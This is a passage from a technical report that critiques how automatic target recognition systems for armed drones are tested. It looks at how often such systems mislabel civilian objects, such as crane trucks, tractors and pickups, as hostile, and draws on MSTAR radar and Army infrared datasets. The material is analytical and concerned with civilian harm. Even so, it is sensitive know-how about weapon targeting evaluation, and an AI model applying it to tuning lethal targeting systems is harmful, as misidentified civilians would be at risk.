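Target classes are those the system has to name, and test classes are all those that appear in the test, known or not. A closed-set test of a five-class recogniser has an openness of 1 − √(10/10) = 0. Adding 40 unfamiliar object types raises the number of test classes to 45 and the openness to 1 − √(10/50) = 0.55.

Openness depends only on the number of classes. A test with 40 kinds of shed has the same openness as one with 40 kinds of truck carrying long loads, although the second is much harder for a system that looks for rocket launchers. When Vaze and colleagues raised the number of unknown classes tenfold, openness by this formula rose from 0.18 to 0.59, but AUROC hardly changed. Choosing unknown classes that were similar to the known ones lowered AUROC far more, and that choice does not affect openness. Evaluators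 can report openness, but a high value is weak evidence that a test was hard.

### Results for each object type

Suppose a small test of a recogniser with only military classes has 400 images of 40 civilian object types, ten of each. At the threshold the army will use, the recogniser accepts 60 images as targets, so the hostile-label rate is 60/400, or 15%. The breakdown by type might look like this:

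| Hostile labels out of 10 images | Object types | Hostile labels in total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

Four types, perhaps a drilling rig, a concrete pump, a crane truck and a truck carrying pipes, receive a hostile label in 36 of their combined 40 images (90%). The other 36 types receive a hostile label in 24 of 360 images (6.7%). The overall rate of 15% is far too low for the first four types and more than twice the rate for the rest.

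A recogniser that gave one hostile label to each of 20 types and two to each of the other 20 would also have 60 in total, and so the same 15% rate. Its errors would probably come from unlucky angles or poor images, and the developer would have to look for the conditions that cause them. In the original case, the errors apparently come from the four trucks' appearance. The army could forbid use of the recogniser near building sites and drilling work, or the developer could train it on more trucks with mounted equipment. The pooled rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show which response makes sense.

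The pooled rate also changes with the number of hard cases. Without the four trucks, it would be 6.7%. With four more types that the recogniser labels hostile as often as the trucks, it would be 96/440, or 22%. If the evaluators publish the results for each type, a reader can recalculate the rate for any mixture of types.

One useful mixture is the district's own. Suppose it has 2,000 machines, and the four types account for only ten of them. If every other machine has the 6.7% rate, the rate across all the district's machines is

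(10 × 0.90 + 1,990 × 0.067) / 2,000 = 7.1%

If a pipeline project brings in more of these trucks, so that they make up 400 of the 2,000 machines, the same classifier has a rate of 23%.

Errors can also be counted by type. In this test, four of the 40 types (10%) receive a hostile label in most of their images, and 22 (55%) receive at least one. The second number matters if a drone takes many pictures as it approaches and can act on a single hostile label. It grows with the number of images per type, so it can be compared only between tests that use the same number per type.

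Pictures of the same machine largely repeat one another, so the test contains closer to 40 independent observations than 400. The uncertainty around the 15% is therefore much wider than it would be with 400 independent images.

Rabinowitz and colleagues raised a similar complaint in 2025 about the known classes. Overall scores hide how unevenly a threshold affects them, because a threshold that removes few correct labels from an easy class can remove most of them from a hard one. They set the threshold to accept 10% of the unknown images, measured the correct classification rate for each of 1,000 classes, and divided the spread of those rates by their average. With a varied collection of web photographs as the unknowns, the result was 0.38 for the highest softmax probability and 0.17 for GHOST. A test of a target recogniser should therefore also report results for each listed vehicle, since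 with a high threshold it might name tanks reliably but hardly ever name scout cars.

Breaking the results down by the conditions in the test plan also helps explain the errors. If 20 of the 24 scattered errors came from images taken an hour after sunset, warm engines would be the first cause to suspect.

### Objects that a detector never finds

So far the classifier has received a picture of one object. In use, the detector must first find that object in a much larger scene. An unfamiliar civilian object can then be given a known label, rejected, or missed. Detectors usually discard detections below their own confidence threshold, so the rejection method never receives those objects.

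Researchers count a detection as matching a real object if the two boxes around them overlap enough, usually by at least half of the area they cover together. Four measures are common:

- Absolute open-set error (A-OSE) is the number of unfamiliar objects that the detector labels as a known class.
- Normalised open-set error (nOSE) is A-OSE divided by the number of labelled unfamiliar objects in the test.
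- Unknown recall is the share of unfamiliar objects that the detector finds and labels "unknown".
- Wilderness impact (WI) is the loss of precision on known classes that unfamiliar objects cause. Precision is the share of the detector's known-class labels that are correct.

*Objects in Semantic Topology* (2021) gives the formula for wilderness impact as

WI = P_K / P_K∪U − 1

where P_K is precision in a test with only known objects and P_K∪U is precision when unfamiliar objects are present too. If the detector has TP correct and FP incorrect detections of known classes without the unfamiliar objects, then P_K = TP/(TP + FP). The unfamiliar objects add A-OSE more incorrect detections, so P_K∪U = TP/(TP + FP + A-OSE). Dividing one by the other gives

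WI = A-OSE / (TP + FP)

which is the form that *Unsupervised Recognition of Unknown Objects for Open-World Object Detection* (2023) uses.

Suppose a set of test scenes contains 200 unfamiliar civilian objects, and the detector makes 150 correct and 10 incorrect detections of known military vehicles. It labels 20 of the civilian objects as military, rejects 60, and does not detect the other 120.

| Outcome for a civilian object | Number | Effect on A-OSE and nOSE | Effect on unknown recall | AUROC and FPR95 |
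|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected and labelled military | 20 | Raises both | Lowers it | Included |
| Detected and rejected | 60 | Counts as no error | Raises it | Included |
| Never detected | 120 | Counts as no error | Lowers it | Left out |

A-OSE is 20, nOSE is 20/200 = 10%, unknown recall is 60/200 = 30%, and WI is 20/160 = 0.125. Because every known class is military, nOSE is the rate at which the whole system labels civilian objects hostile. But the detector found only 80 of the 200 objects, and it labelled 20 of those, or 25%, hostile. If the drone flew lower and the detector found all 200, the overall rate could rise from 10% to about 25%, assuming that the missed objects resemble the detected ones. Evaluators should therefore report how many objects were labelled hostile, labelled unknown and missed, along with the height and detection threshold used.

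A missed object matters less here than in driving, where a car may hit something its software failed to detect. A tractor the detector misses gets no hostile label, so the system does not select it as a target. But the tractor could be next to a real target, and someone judging the danger to bystanders from the system's output alone would not know it was there.

The survey *Open World Object Detection* (2024) lists two measures that score the two stages separately. Unknown detection recall is the share of unfamiliar objects that the detector finds, whatever label it gives them. Unknown detection precision is the share of those found objects that it labels unknown. In the example, recall is 80/200 = 40% and precision is 60/80 = 75%.

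Wilderness impact (WI) is the hardest of these measures to interpret for civilian harm, because it also depends on how many known objects are in the test. If the evaluators doubled the number of military vehicles, WI would fall to about 0.06 even if the detector still mislabelled 20 civilian objects. *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (2024) reports a detector that labelled 1,700 unknown objects as known but had a WI of only 0.018. Papers also calculate WI differently. Several use the threshold at which the detector finds 80% of known objects, while *OSAD* (2024), a study of aircraft detection in radar images, uses a confidence of 0.5 and multiplies the result by 100.

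*Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) criticises A-OSE and WI for counting only unknown objects labelled as known, not known objects labelled as unknown, and for describing a detector at a single operating point. Results at more operating points are useful for choosing a detector for general use, but an evaluator of a particular weapon wants the result at the operating point the weapon uses. WI at 80% recall usually describes a different one. Unknown recall has a similar problem, because *Unsupervised Recognition of Unknown Objects* counts every "unknown" detection with a score above 0.05, and a fielded system might discard detections that weak.

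*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of AUROC and FPR95 for detectors. It examines a widely used test in which a detector trained on one set of classes runs on images that supposedly contain none of them. Every detection counts as wrong, and the two measures show how well a rejection method recognises these wrong detections. In one part of the test, a standard detector detected nothing in 59% of the images, so the objects in those images had no effect on the published scores for that part. Some images also contained objects from the known classes, such as people and dining tables.

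Montoya and colleagues removed those images by hand and divided the rest by how closely the unfamiliar objects resembled the known ones. AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear trend between the groups, but the detector measures did. On average, the systems correctly identified about 14% of the similar objects as unknown, and only 3% to 9% of the least similar ones, depending on the method. They also labelled similar objects as known classes more often. A detector trained on vehicles may therefore be more likely to detect a crane truck than a haystack, but also more likely to mislabel it as a known class.

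These measures also have a weakness, because they require someone to label every object in the images. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes that common detection datasets are not fully labelled, which biases the results for unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues recommend keeping AUROC and FPR95 alongside the detector measures partly for this reason. In the farming district, the evaluators know what each machine they photograph is, but a van parked in the background needs a label too. If nobody had labelled the van and the system called it a troop carrier, nOSE would not count the error.

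### Practice in face identification

Face identification has long had a similar problem. A system compares a photograph with a gallery of enrolled people, and the person in the photograph may not be among them. Any name it returns for such a person is wrong and, as Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, point out, can lead to a wrongful arrest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates these systems with two error rates. The false positive identification rate covers searches for people who are not in the gallery:

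FPIR(θ) = (searches for absent people that return someone with a score of at least θ) / (all searches for absent people)

The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return them. NIST publishes this rate and the false positive identification rate as functions of the threshold. Dhamija and colleagues adapted the OSCR curve from a similar curve in face recognition.

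The gallery in a face test corresponds to the target list, and FPIR to the hostile-label rate of a recogniser with only military classes. But a face test can sample unfamiliar cases much more thoroughly. Pangelinan and colleagues searched for 2,123 different people, each a new case. A target recognition test with 40 object types has only 40 such cases, and a crane truck differs from a haystack much more than one face differs from another.

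Their experiments also show how a fixed threshold can mislead. They set one threshold on good mugshots and kept it while blurring the photographs or reducing their resolution. As quality fell, the system still rejected nearly 100% of the people who were not in the gallery, but it accepted fewer than 2% of those who were. They add that poor images can also raise false positives, as earlier studies found rates above 20% in systems that were almost perfect on good photographs.

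Readjusting the threshold for each level of photo quality worked much better, but in practice an operator would already need to know who was enrolled to do this. The proposed alternative uses ten separately trained systems and accepts a match only if all ten return the same person. On poor photographs, it was about as accurate overall as the readjusted threshold.

If the farming evaluators used the same threshold for midday, sunset and dawn, they could find a hostile-label rate near zero at dawn because the recogniser was rejecting almost everything, including tanks. They would notice this only if they also reported the correct classification rate at dawn.

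## Tests on radar images

Radar has the longest published record of tests with confusers, and many of those tests use one set of images from the 1990s. Most of the images show Soviet-designed combat vehicles, so researchers who use the set to test rejection mostly measure how a classifier treats unfamiliar military vehicles.

### The MSTAR images

The Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme (MSTAR) collected the images, and two US military research bodies, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, released them. A radar from Sandia National Laboratories recorded vehicles near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Its resolution was one foot (about 30 cm), so a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers roughly 260 resolution cells. The radar imaged each vehicle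 from many directions, at angles between 15 and 45 degrees below the horizontal.

The programme aimed to recognise vehicles whose appearance changes. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) lists what the programme would vary: the viewing angle, turrets and other moving parts, added equipment, partial concealment, and differences between vehicles of one type. None of these adds an unfamiliar type of object.

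In *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross count 17,096 images of 11 object types in the public release. They use eight types only as targets: two tanks, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun and four lighter armoured vehicles. The other three, used only as confusers, are a D7 bulldozer, a ZIL-131 truck and SLICY, a metal test object made of simple shapes. The release also includes 100 clutter scenes, which are images of empty countryside and built-up ground. Wise and colleagues ran a detector over these scenes and kept 1,160 places that looked something like a target.

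| Object that is not a weapon | Images | Individual objects |
|---|---|---|
| D7 bulldozer | 573 | 1 |
| ZIL-131 truck | 573 | 1 |
| SLICY | 2,539 | 1 |
| Clutter: small buildings, vehicles and other isolated man-made objects | 345 | Not recorded |
| Clutter: fences, roads and other man-made edges | 189 | Not recorded |
| Clutter: large buildings, parking lots | 122 | Not recorded |

The 17,096 images include one bulldozer and one truck, which together account for 6.7% of the images. The radar recorded the bulldozer 274 times at 15 degrees, or about once every 1.3 degrees around a full circle. If a classifier rejects 270 of those 274 images, that is evidence only that it can reject this particular bulldozer at this site.

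Neither the ZIL-131 truck nor the D7 bulldozer is a clear example of a civilian object. Soviet industry built the ZIL-131 for the army, so one near a front line may well be a military objective even though it carries no weapon. Armies use bulldozers too, but a building contractor might also own a D7, which makes it the only plausibly civilian vehicle among the 11 types.

The clutter may contain more civilian objects than the vehicle images do, since it includes buildings, parked vehicles and fences. But Wise and colleagues sorted it by its appearance in the radar image, not by records from the ground. An evaluator could therefore measure how often a recogniser labels the 345 isolated objects hostile, but could not tell which kinds of building or vehicle caused the errors.

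### High scores close to the training conditions

In the usual MSTAR test, developers train a classifier on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on images of the same vehicles taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify 97% to 99% of the test images correctly. The small change in angle makes this easier, and so does the background. Shaya cites work by Heiligers and Huizing on a network with 97.6% accuracy that relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle classes.

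Specialists already considered this kind of problem among the easier ones in the field in 1998. In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Dudgeon (1998) wrote that developers could generally solve problems in which the targets looked as expected and the background was uniform, given a minimum of roughly 50 to 100 pixels on the target. MSTAR's vehicles easily exceed that minimum. He wrote that recognisers did less well when targets varied or stood among many other man-made objects.

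Dudgeon expected that in most real situations a recogniser would encounter objects missing from its database. He thought confusers, the objects a recogniser might mistake for targets, were hard to model because developers may know too little about them and have too few images. He also warned that testing an algorithm on a large dataset may reveal little about how it will perform in situations the data don't cover. Among other things, he recommended describing background and confusing objects better, but the public MSTAR images, which include only one bulldozer, did little to meet that recommendation.

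### Ten practice missions

The Air Force Research Laboratory posted AdaptSAPS, a standard exercise with confusers built from the MSTAR images, in August 2003. It has ten "missions" of 120 images each. The recogniser starts with 72 images of one T-72 tank and 72 of the plainest clutter, mostly grass and forest canopy. For each image in a mission, it estimates the probability that the image contains a target.

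SLICY is the only confuser in six of the missions. The truck appears in three missions and the bulldozer in two, and the first mission has no confusers. In the sixth mission, "Confusers", 40% of the images show T-72s, 30% show clutter and 30% show the three confusers, which makes 36 confuser images, or about 12 of each type.

The exercise was for systems that learn during use, so after each answer the software gave the recogniser the correct label, "target" or "no target". A bulldozer is unfamiliar only the first time it appears. By the twelfth bulldozer image, the recogniser has received 11 others labelled "no target", and the bulldozer has become an in-library confuser.

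The area under the ROC curve also counts confusers and clutter alike as non-targets. Suppose a recogniser scores every T-72 above all the clutter but below every confuser. The second mission has 48 tanks, 60 clutter images and 12 images of SLICY, so the area is 60/72, or 0.83. In the "Confusers" mission, half of the 72 non-targets are confusers, and the area falls to 0.50, although the recogniser makes the same mistake on every confuser in both missions.

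Wise and colleagues also assumed that the year of collection, 1995 or 1996, made no significant difference to an image. All the clutter came from Alabama, while the bulldozer, truck and SLICY came from Florida. The assumption now looks doubtful, because Shaya's network could identify most MSTAR vehicles from the background alone.

### Confuser models

A simple recogniser stores example images of each target, compares a new image with them, and declares a target if the match is close enough. Ross, Bryant and Zelnio (2005), in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, tested the effect of also storing examples of confusers.

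The tests measured the match between two images by mean squared error, the average squared difference between them. Suppose an image of a tracked loader differs from the closest tank example by 0.30, and the limit for a match is 0.35. A recogniser that stores only target images declares a target. If it also stores bulldozer images and the closest of those differs by only 0.20, it can reject the loader, although it has no loader images. This works only if the new object is more like a stored confuser than a stored target. A truck carrying a long slanted load might still match a rocket launcher better than any bulldozer.

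Ross and colleagues also modelled how often targets and confusers produce each match score s, which turns the score into a probability:

P(target | s) = P(s | target) P(target) / [P(s | target) P(target) + P(s | confuser) P(confuser)]

If 10% of target images and 40% of confuser images give a score like the loader's, and targets are as common as confusers, the probability that an object with that score is a target is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.20. If there are nine confusers for every target, it is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.36), or about 0.03. The answer also depends on how well the modelled scores describe new confusers. Dudgeon noted that engineers often assume bell-shaped distributions, but real scores include more extreme values, so calculations can underestimate the false-alarm rate.

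The tests used the public MSTAR images. For out-of-library confusers, the results were:

| Setting | Without the added models | With confuser and likelihood models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of confusers declared targets | 40% of targets detected | 65% of targets detected |
| 90% of targets detected | 50% of confusers declared targets | 35% of confusers declared targets |

So examples of some confusers did help the system recognise others as non-targets, which is the main evidence for the method. The errors were still large. If set to detect 90% of targets, the system would have labelled about a third of the unfamiliar confusers as targets.

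Ross and colleagues also report that confuser models raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.88 to 0.94, but the higher figure can hardly describe the out-of-library confusers. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives areas of about 0.76 without the added models and 0.84 with them. An area of 0.94 would require the curve to rise almost vertically immediately after each point. The reported 0.88 and 0.94 probably include confusers that the recogniser had models of, so the out-of-library results are the relevant ones for a tractor.

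The typical error in the probabilities also fell, from 0.27 to 0.09, which helps an operator decide how far to trust a label. But MSTAR has only 11 object types to divide among targets, modelled confusers and new confusers, so each of these results can be based on only a few new types.

Later researchers have drawn similar curves for vehicles outside the training set, which they often call outliers. *Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification* (Srinivas, 2013) includes ROC curves for outlier rejection on MSTAR alongside tables of accuracy on known vehicles. Each curve plots the share of targets accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold changes. The two rows of Ross and colleagues' table are points on such curves.

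### The Air Force Research Laboratory study of 2025

Radar images of real vehicles are expensive, so developers also make synthetic ones by simulating how radar waves bounce off a three-dimensional computer model. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) examined how well networks trained mainly on synthetic images can identify targets and reject confusers in measured images.

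The researchers took their data from SAMPLE, which pairs measured MSTAR images with simulated versions, and added more MSTAR vehicles to form SAMPLE+. The networks learned to name ten classes, called mission targets. Of the other classes, three were in-library confusers and the rest were out-of-library confusers.

Flynn and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on synthetic images of the first 13 classes plus 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 measured ones. Even 250 is only about 19 per class. They tested the network on all the other measured images. For each amount of measured data, they trained 25 copies that differed only in their random starting weights.

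Training used the Objectosphere loss so that confusers would produce short feature vectors. The printed formula for the loss includes out-of-library confusers as well, but according to the description of the data they were not used in training, so this is probably a notation error. At test time the system averages the length of the feature vector over all the networks and rejects the image if the average falls below a threshold.

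Flynn and colleagues tried two ways of combining the 25 networks to classify an image that passes. One averages their outputs. The other feeds the outputs into a small additional network, which learns how much weight to give each one.

| Networks | Measured images in training | AUROC, targets against confusers | Targets named correctly, no rejection | All test images handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
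| 1 | 0 | 0.823 | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| 25, averaged | 0 | 0.797 | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| 25, additional network | 0 | 0.813 | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| 1 | 250 | 0.912 | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 25, averaged | 250 | 0.952 | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| 25, additional network | 250 | 0.951 | 91.8% | 76.3% |

The 250 measured images made the largest difference, doubling a single network's accuracy on targets. Combining 25 networks raised both accuracy and AUROC with those images but lowered both without them, apparently because the networks then made the same mistakes.

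The single network trained only on synthetic images named fewer than half of the targets correctly, yet its AUROC was 0.823. When rejecting a confuser counted as a correct answer, the additional network trained without measured images scored 39.4%, although it named only 32.5% of the targets correctly.

With 250 measured images and averaged outputs, accuracy falls from 92.2% on targets alone to 74.0% on targets and confusers together. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the loss to confusers that the system labelled as classes 6 and 9. Both classes are mission targets, so these are the kind of error that matters for civilian objects, and they are concentrated in two of the ten labels. But the paper identifies vehicles only by number, so a reader can't tell which targets the confusers were mistaken for, or whether the bulldozer was among them.

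The additional network appeared to reject about 10% more of the confusers than averaging did. In the method as written, though, rejection depends only on the average length of the feature vectors, which the additional network does not change. The gain may come from a different threshold or a different batch of trained networks.

The last column depends heavily on the threshold. Flynn and colleagues plot the share of confusers caught against the share of targets wrongly rejected, and choose the threshold where the first exceeds the second by the most. They would choose a threshold that catches 85% of confusers and rejects 10% of targets, a difference of 75 points, over one that catches 95% and rejects 25%, a difference of 70. This rule treats accepting 1% of confusers as equally bad as rejecting 1% of targets, and an army with crane trucks in the area might weigh the two differently.

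Flynn and colleagues do not state which images produced that plot. They set aside a small part of the training images for validation but never mention using it to choose the threshold, and they introduce the plot as a measure of their test results. So the threshold apparently comes from the test images, including the out-of-library confusers. If so, the results in the last column are somewhat optimistic, but the AUROC column is unaffected.

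The test also includes all the measured images left over from training, and it gives the same label to in-library confusers, which the networks had learned to reject, and out-of-library confusers, which they had never seen. The last column therefore combines both kinds, and the AUROC column may too.

### What the "unknown" classes are

Flynn and colleagues drew their unfamiliar classes from MSTAR and SAMPLE, so these were almost certainly military vehicles, with the bulldozer as a possible exception. Using military vehicles as the unfamiliar classes is common because researchers usually build an open-set test by training on some of a dataset's classes and holding out the rest, and eight of MSTAR's ten vehicle classes are combat vehicles.

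If the researcher holds out three of the ten classes at random, there is a 47% chance (56/120) that all three are combat vehicles. There is a 30% chance that the bulldozer is one of the three, but its result is then usually hidden in an average with the other two. On average, only a fifth of the held-out classes are not combat vehicles, however many the researcher holds out.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trains networks on simulated images of SAMPLE's ten classes. One of its outlier sets is 7,200 images of random noise. Rejecting noise is a reasonable check that a method works at all, but a drilling rig looks nothing like noise because it gives a structured pattern of strong echoes.

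Studies of ships are the clearest exception to the military pattern. Awais and colleagues held out one class from a set of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. Both the known and unknown classes were civilian, so no ship could receive a hostile label. *OSAD* deals with aircraft, so it provides no evidence about vehicles or buildings on a farm.

Some developers work around the shortage of confusers by making artificial ones. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) generates new classes during training to cover regions where the classifier has no examples. *A comprehensive framework for out of distribution detection* (2025) also uses generated outliers and reports clearly better rejection than earlier methods on several radar datasets. Artificial examples made by altering or mixing images of known vehicles will probably resemble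 those vehicles. They should help the software reject a slightly different tank, but there is little reason to expect them to help as much with a greenhouse frame.

In the MSTAR vehicle tests, the unknowns are therefore mostly other military vehicles, but this is not true of radar research as a whole. Testing whether a system labels unfamiliar civilian objects as hostile requires training it on military classes and then showing it civilian objects it was not trained on. The MSTAR tests train on military classes but include hardly any unfamiliar civilian objects. The ship tests do include such objects, but none of their known classes are military.

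### Military vehicles as stand-ins for civilian ones

The MSTAR results are arguably cautious estimates of how well classifiers reject civilian objects. Unfamiliar objects are generally harder to reject when they resemble the known classes, and a T-62 tank resembles a T-72 more closely than a tractor does. A system that rejects most T-62s might therefore reject nearly all tractors.

Objects that look alike to the eye do not necessarily look alike in radar. In See and colleagues' search test, a tracked military cargo vehicle was a poor confuser for a missile launcher, possibly because its echo was too different. Presumably, a steel trailer or a folded crane boom can also give an echo like that of an armoured vehicle despite looking different.

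MSTAR vehicles stand alone on open ground, while farm machines often stand beside barns, fences and other machines. Dudgeon listed backgrounds full of man-made objects among the conditions that make recognisers perform worse. Results from a few combat vehicles on a test range are therefore weak evidence of how well a recogniser would work in a farmyard.

Tuning the threshold on military vehicles can also make it too lenient. An army might not mind if a recogniser labels an unlisted T-62 as a T-72, so a developer may choose a threshold that allows many such errors, but the same threshold would apply to crane trucks.

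*Wide Angle SAR Data for Target Discrimination Research* (Dungan, Ash and colleagues) describes a public release of radar data on 56 targets, 33 of them civilian vehicles, collected by an aircraft that circled an area 5 km across 31 times. Many of the vehicles are repeated models, so there are fewer than 33 object types. ATRNet-STAR has 40 civilian models. An evaluator could test a recogniser trained on MSTAR with either set, but the radar, ground and viewing angles would all differ from those in its training images of tanks, so a low rate of hostile labels would be weak evidence.

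Simulation is a cheaper way to get images of both kinds of object under the same conditions. An evaluator with three-dimensional models of a drilling rig, a concrete pump and a combine harvester could calculate radar images of all three from any angle. The risk is that simulated images may not match real ones closely enough. Networks that Flynn and colleagues trained only on synthetic images correctly named 43% or fewer of the real targets. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* says its data are meant to help narrow the gap between synthetic and measured images, and calls the problem unsolved.

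A recogniser might therefore reject a simulated harvester because it looks simulated. The evaluator can check for this with simulated images of the listed targets, which SAMPLE provides for some vehicles. If the recogniser accepts 90% of measured T-72 images but only 30% of simulated ones, a low rate of hostile labels on simulated harvesters is weak evidence that it would reject real ones.

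## Tests on infrared and visible-light images

A US Army collection of infrared and visible-light images includes two civilian vehicles, a pickup truck and a sport utility vehicle (SUV), whereas the public MSTAR radar images include only one plausibly civilian vehicle, a bulldozer. The same two cameras recorded the Army collection's civilian and combat vehicles, so a recogniser can't reject the civilian ones merely because a different sensor recorded them. Researchers have run open-set tests on this collection, but their published scores combine the two civilian vehicles with military ones.

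### The Army's image collection

*ATR Algorithm Development Image Database*, from the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), describes pictures of people, foreign military vehicles and civilian vehicles, taken at various distances and angles in visible light and in mid-wave infrared, a band in which cameras record heat. The Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate made the images, and DSIAC distributes them. The package also has weather records and a calculated temperature difference between each object and its background, whereas the farming plan could only infer heat from the time of day. An evaluator could use this data to check whether a recogniser mistakes a pickup for a military vehicle more often when the pickup is warm.

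Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, list 11 vehicle types:

- five tracked military vehicles: the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 and MT-LB troop carriers, the 2S3 howitzer and the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun;
- four wheeled military types: the BRDM-2 scout car, two classes of BTR troop carrier and the D-20 towed howitzer;
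- the pickup and the SUV.

The list has no tractors, harvesters or crane trucks. The pickup and the SUV are also easy compared with the hard cases described earlier, since neither carries anything long or boxy on its back.

### Five known vehicles and three unknown ones

Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, used eight of these types: the pickup, a "sport vehicle" (presumably the SUV) and six combat vehicles. They drew five types at random as the known classes and left the other three out of training. They repeated this with three different draws, training the network three times on each.

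The researchers cut each vehicle out of its picture using the box recorded in the dataset, then resized it to 224 × 224 pixels, keeping its proportions. The test therefore leaves out the detector, and the classifier's input doesn't show how large a vehicle is.

Their method is a variation on the one-classifier-per-class approach. With five classes, each yes-or-no output would see about four negative examples for every positive one and would drift towards "no". So each training image adjusts only two of the outputs:

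loss = −log p_y − min_{i≠y} log(1 − p_i)

Here p_y is the output for the image's own class, and the second term uses the highest output among the wrong classes. If an image of a T-72 scores 0.7 for "T-72", 0.4 for "BMP-2" and 0.1 for each of the other three classes, training raises the T-72 output, lowers the BMP-2 output and leaves the rest alone. After training, an ordinary softmax classifier chooses the class, and the system keeps that label only if the class's own yes-or-no output is at least 0.9.

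The table gives the average AUROC for this method and for the highest softmax probability.

| Distance | Visible, softmax | Visible, new method | Infrared, softmax | Infrared, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.961 | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| 2,000 m | 0.894 | 0.933 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| 3,000 m | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.875 |
| All three together | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.920 | 0.929 |

Distance affected the results more than the choice of method did. In infrared, the new method's AUROC fell by about 0.09 between 1,000 and 3,000 metres, and at 3,000 metres it was only 0.014 higher than softmax's. The new method's standard deviation there was 0.07 to 0.09, several times its lead. The spread probably depends partly on which three vehicles were drawn as unknowns, because some sets are harder to reject than others.

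Safaei and colleagues also measured accuracy when the possible answers were the five known classes and "unknown". On images from all three distances, the new method was right 86.3% of the time in visible light and 86.4% in infrared. Softmax scored 81.1% and 78.1%, and OpenMax 81.6% and 81.4%. At 1,000 metres, the new method reached 91.7% in visible light and 88.6% in infrared. At 3,000 metres, it reached 81.2% in visible light, slightly below OpenMax's 81.8%, and 83.3% in infrared.

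### What the random draw does to the score

There are 56 ways to choose three unknown types from eight. They fall into three groups, depending on whether the unknown types include neither, one or both of the two civilian vehicles.

| Civilian vehicles among the unknowns | Possible draws | Share of draws | Effect of accepting an unknown vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 36% | One military vehicle gets another's name, or a civilian label |
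| One | 30 | 54% | The civilian vehicle gets a hostile label, or the name of the other civilian one |
| Both | 6 | 11% | Any label is hostile, because all five known classes are military |

In 36% of draws, the test has no unfamiliar civilian object. Another 11% hold out both civilian vehicles, which resembles the situation of a real recogniser with a purely military list. Three different draws have a 29% chance of including at least one that holds out both. Safaei and colleagues don't name the vehicles in each draw, so a reader can't tell whether any of theirs did.

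Even a draw that held out both civilian types would not show how often the system labels them hostile, because the third unknown type is military and the AUROC pools all three. If each type has the same number of images, the overall AUROC is the average of the three separate ones. An overall figure of 0.95 could come from 0.99 for each of two combat vehicles and 0.87 for the pickup, or from 0.925 for each combat vehicle and 1 for the pickup.

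Accuracy likewise doesn't show how often the classifier labels civilian vehicles as combat vehicles. Suppose a classifier trained on SUVs but not pickups is tested on 100 images of each of eight types and gets 86% of the 800 right. Its 112 mistakes could include all 100 pickups, each labelled as a combat vehicle, or none of them.

Researchers who have the dataset could settle this without taking new pictures. They could train the system on only the military types, show it the pickup and the SUV, and report how often each gets a military label at the 0.9 threshold. This would give a hostile-label rate, though for only two object types, compared with 40 in the farming plan.

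### Named splits in the 2025 infrared study

Cuellar and colleagues come closer to such a test because they name the unknown types. They used only the infrared images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. If a 7-metre-long vehicle fills the frame, each pixel covers about 22 cm, roughly the thickness of a tank's gun barrel. Some details that distinguish an armed vehicle from an unarmed one may therefore disappear.

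Their system adds a second network to an ordinary classifier and trains it on the same known classes to reproduce a fixed target pattern for each class. The system rescales the second network's output by what is typical for each class, multiplies the result by the classifier's probability and rejects the image if the highest product falls below a threshold. Training uses no unfamiliar objects, so every civilian vehicle would be available for testing.

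| Known classes | Unknown types | AUROC | Best AUROC among three other methods | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military types | T-72, ZSU-23, pickup, SUV | 0.90 | 0.80 | 82.9% |
| Five tracked types, all military | Four wheeled military types, pickup, SUV | 0.79 | 0.67 | 78.7% |
| Four wheeled military types, pickup, SUV | Five tracked types, all military | 0.87 | 0.80 | 69.9% |

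In the first two splits, every known class is military, so any pickup or SUV that the system accepts as a known class gets a hostile label. The third split includes both civilian vehicles in training, so it has no unfamiliar civilian objects.

The pickup and the SUV always share the unknown group with combat vehicles, though. If the four unknown types in the first split had equal numbers of images, an overall AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the AUROC for the two civilian vehicles together could be anywhere from 0.79 to 1. In the second split, they are two of six unknown types, and the same assumption gives a range of 0.37 to 1. If Cuellar and colleagues redrew their ROC curves for the first two splits with only the pickup and the SUV as unknowns, the curves would show how often the two vehicles are labeled hostile at each threshold.

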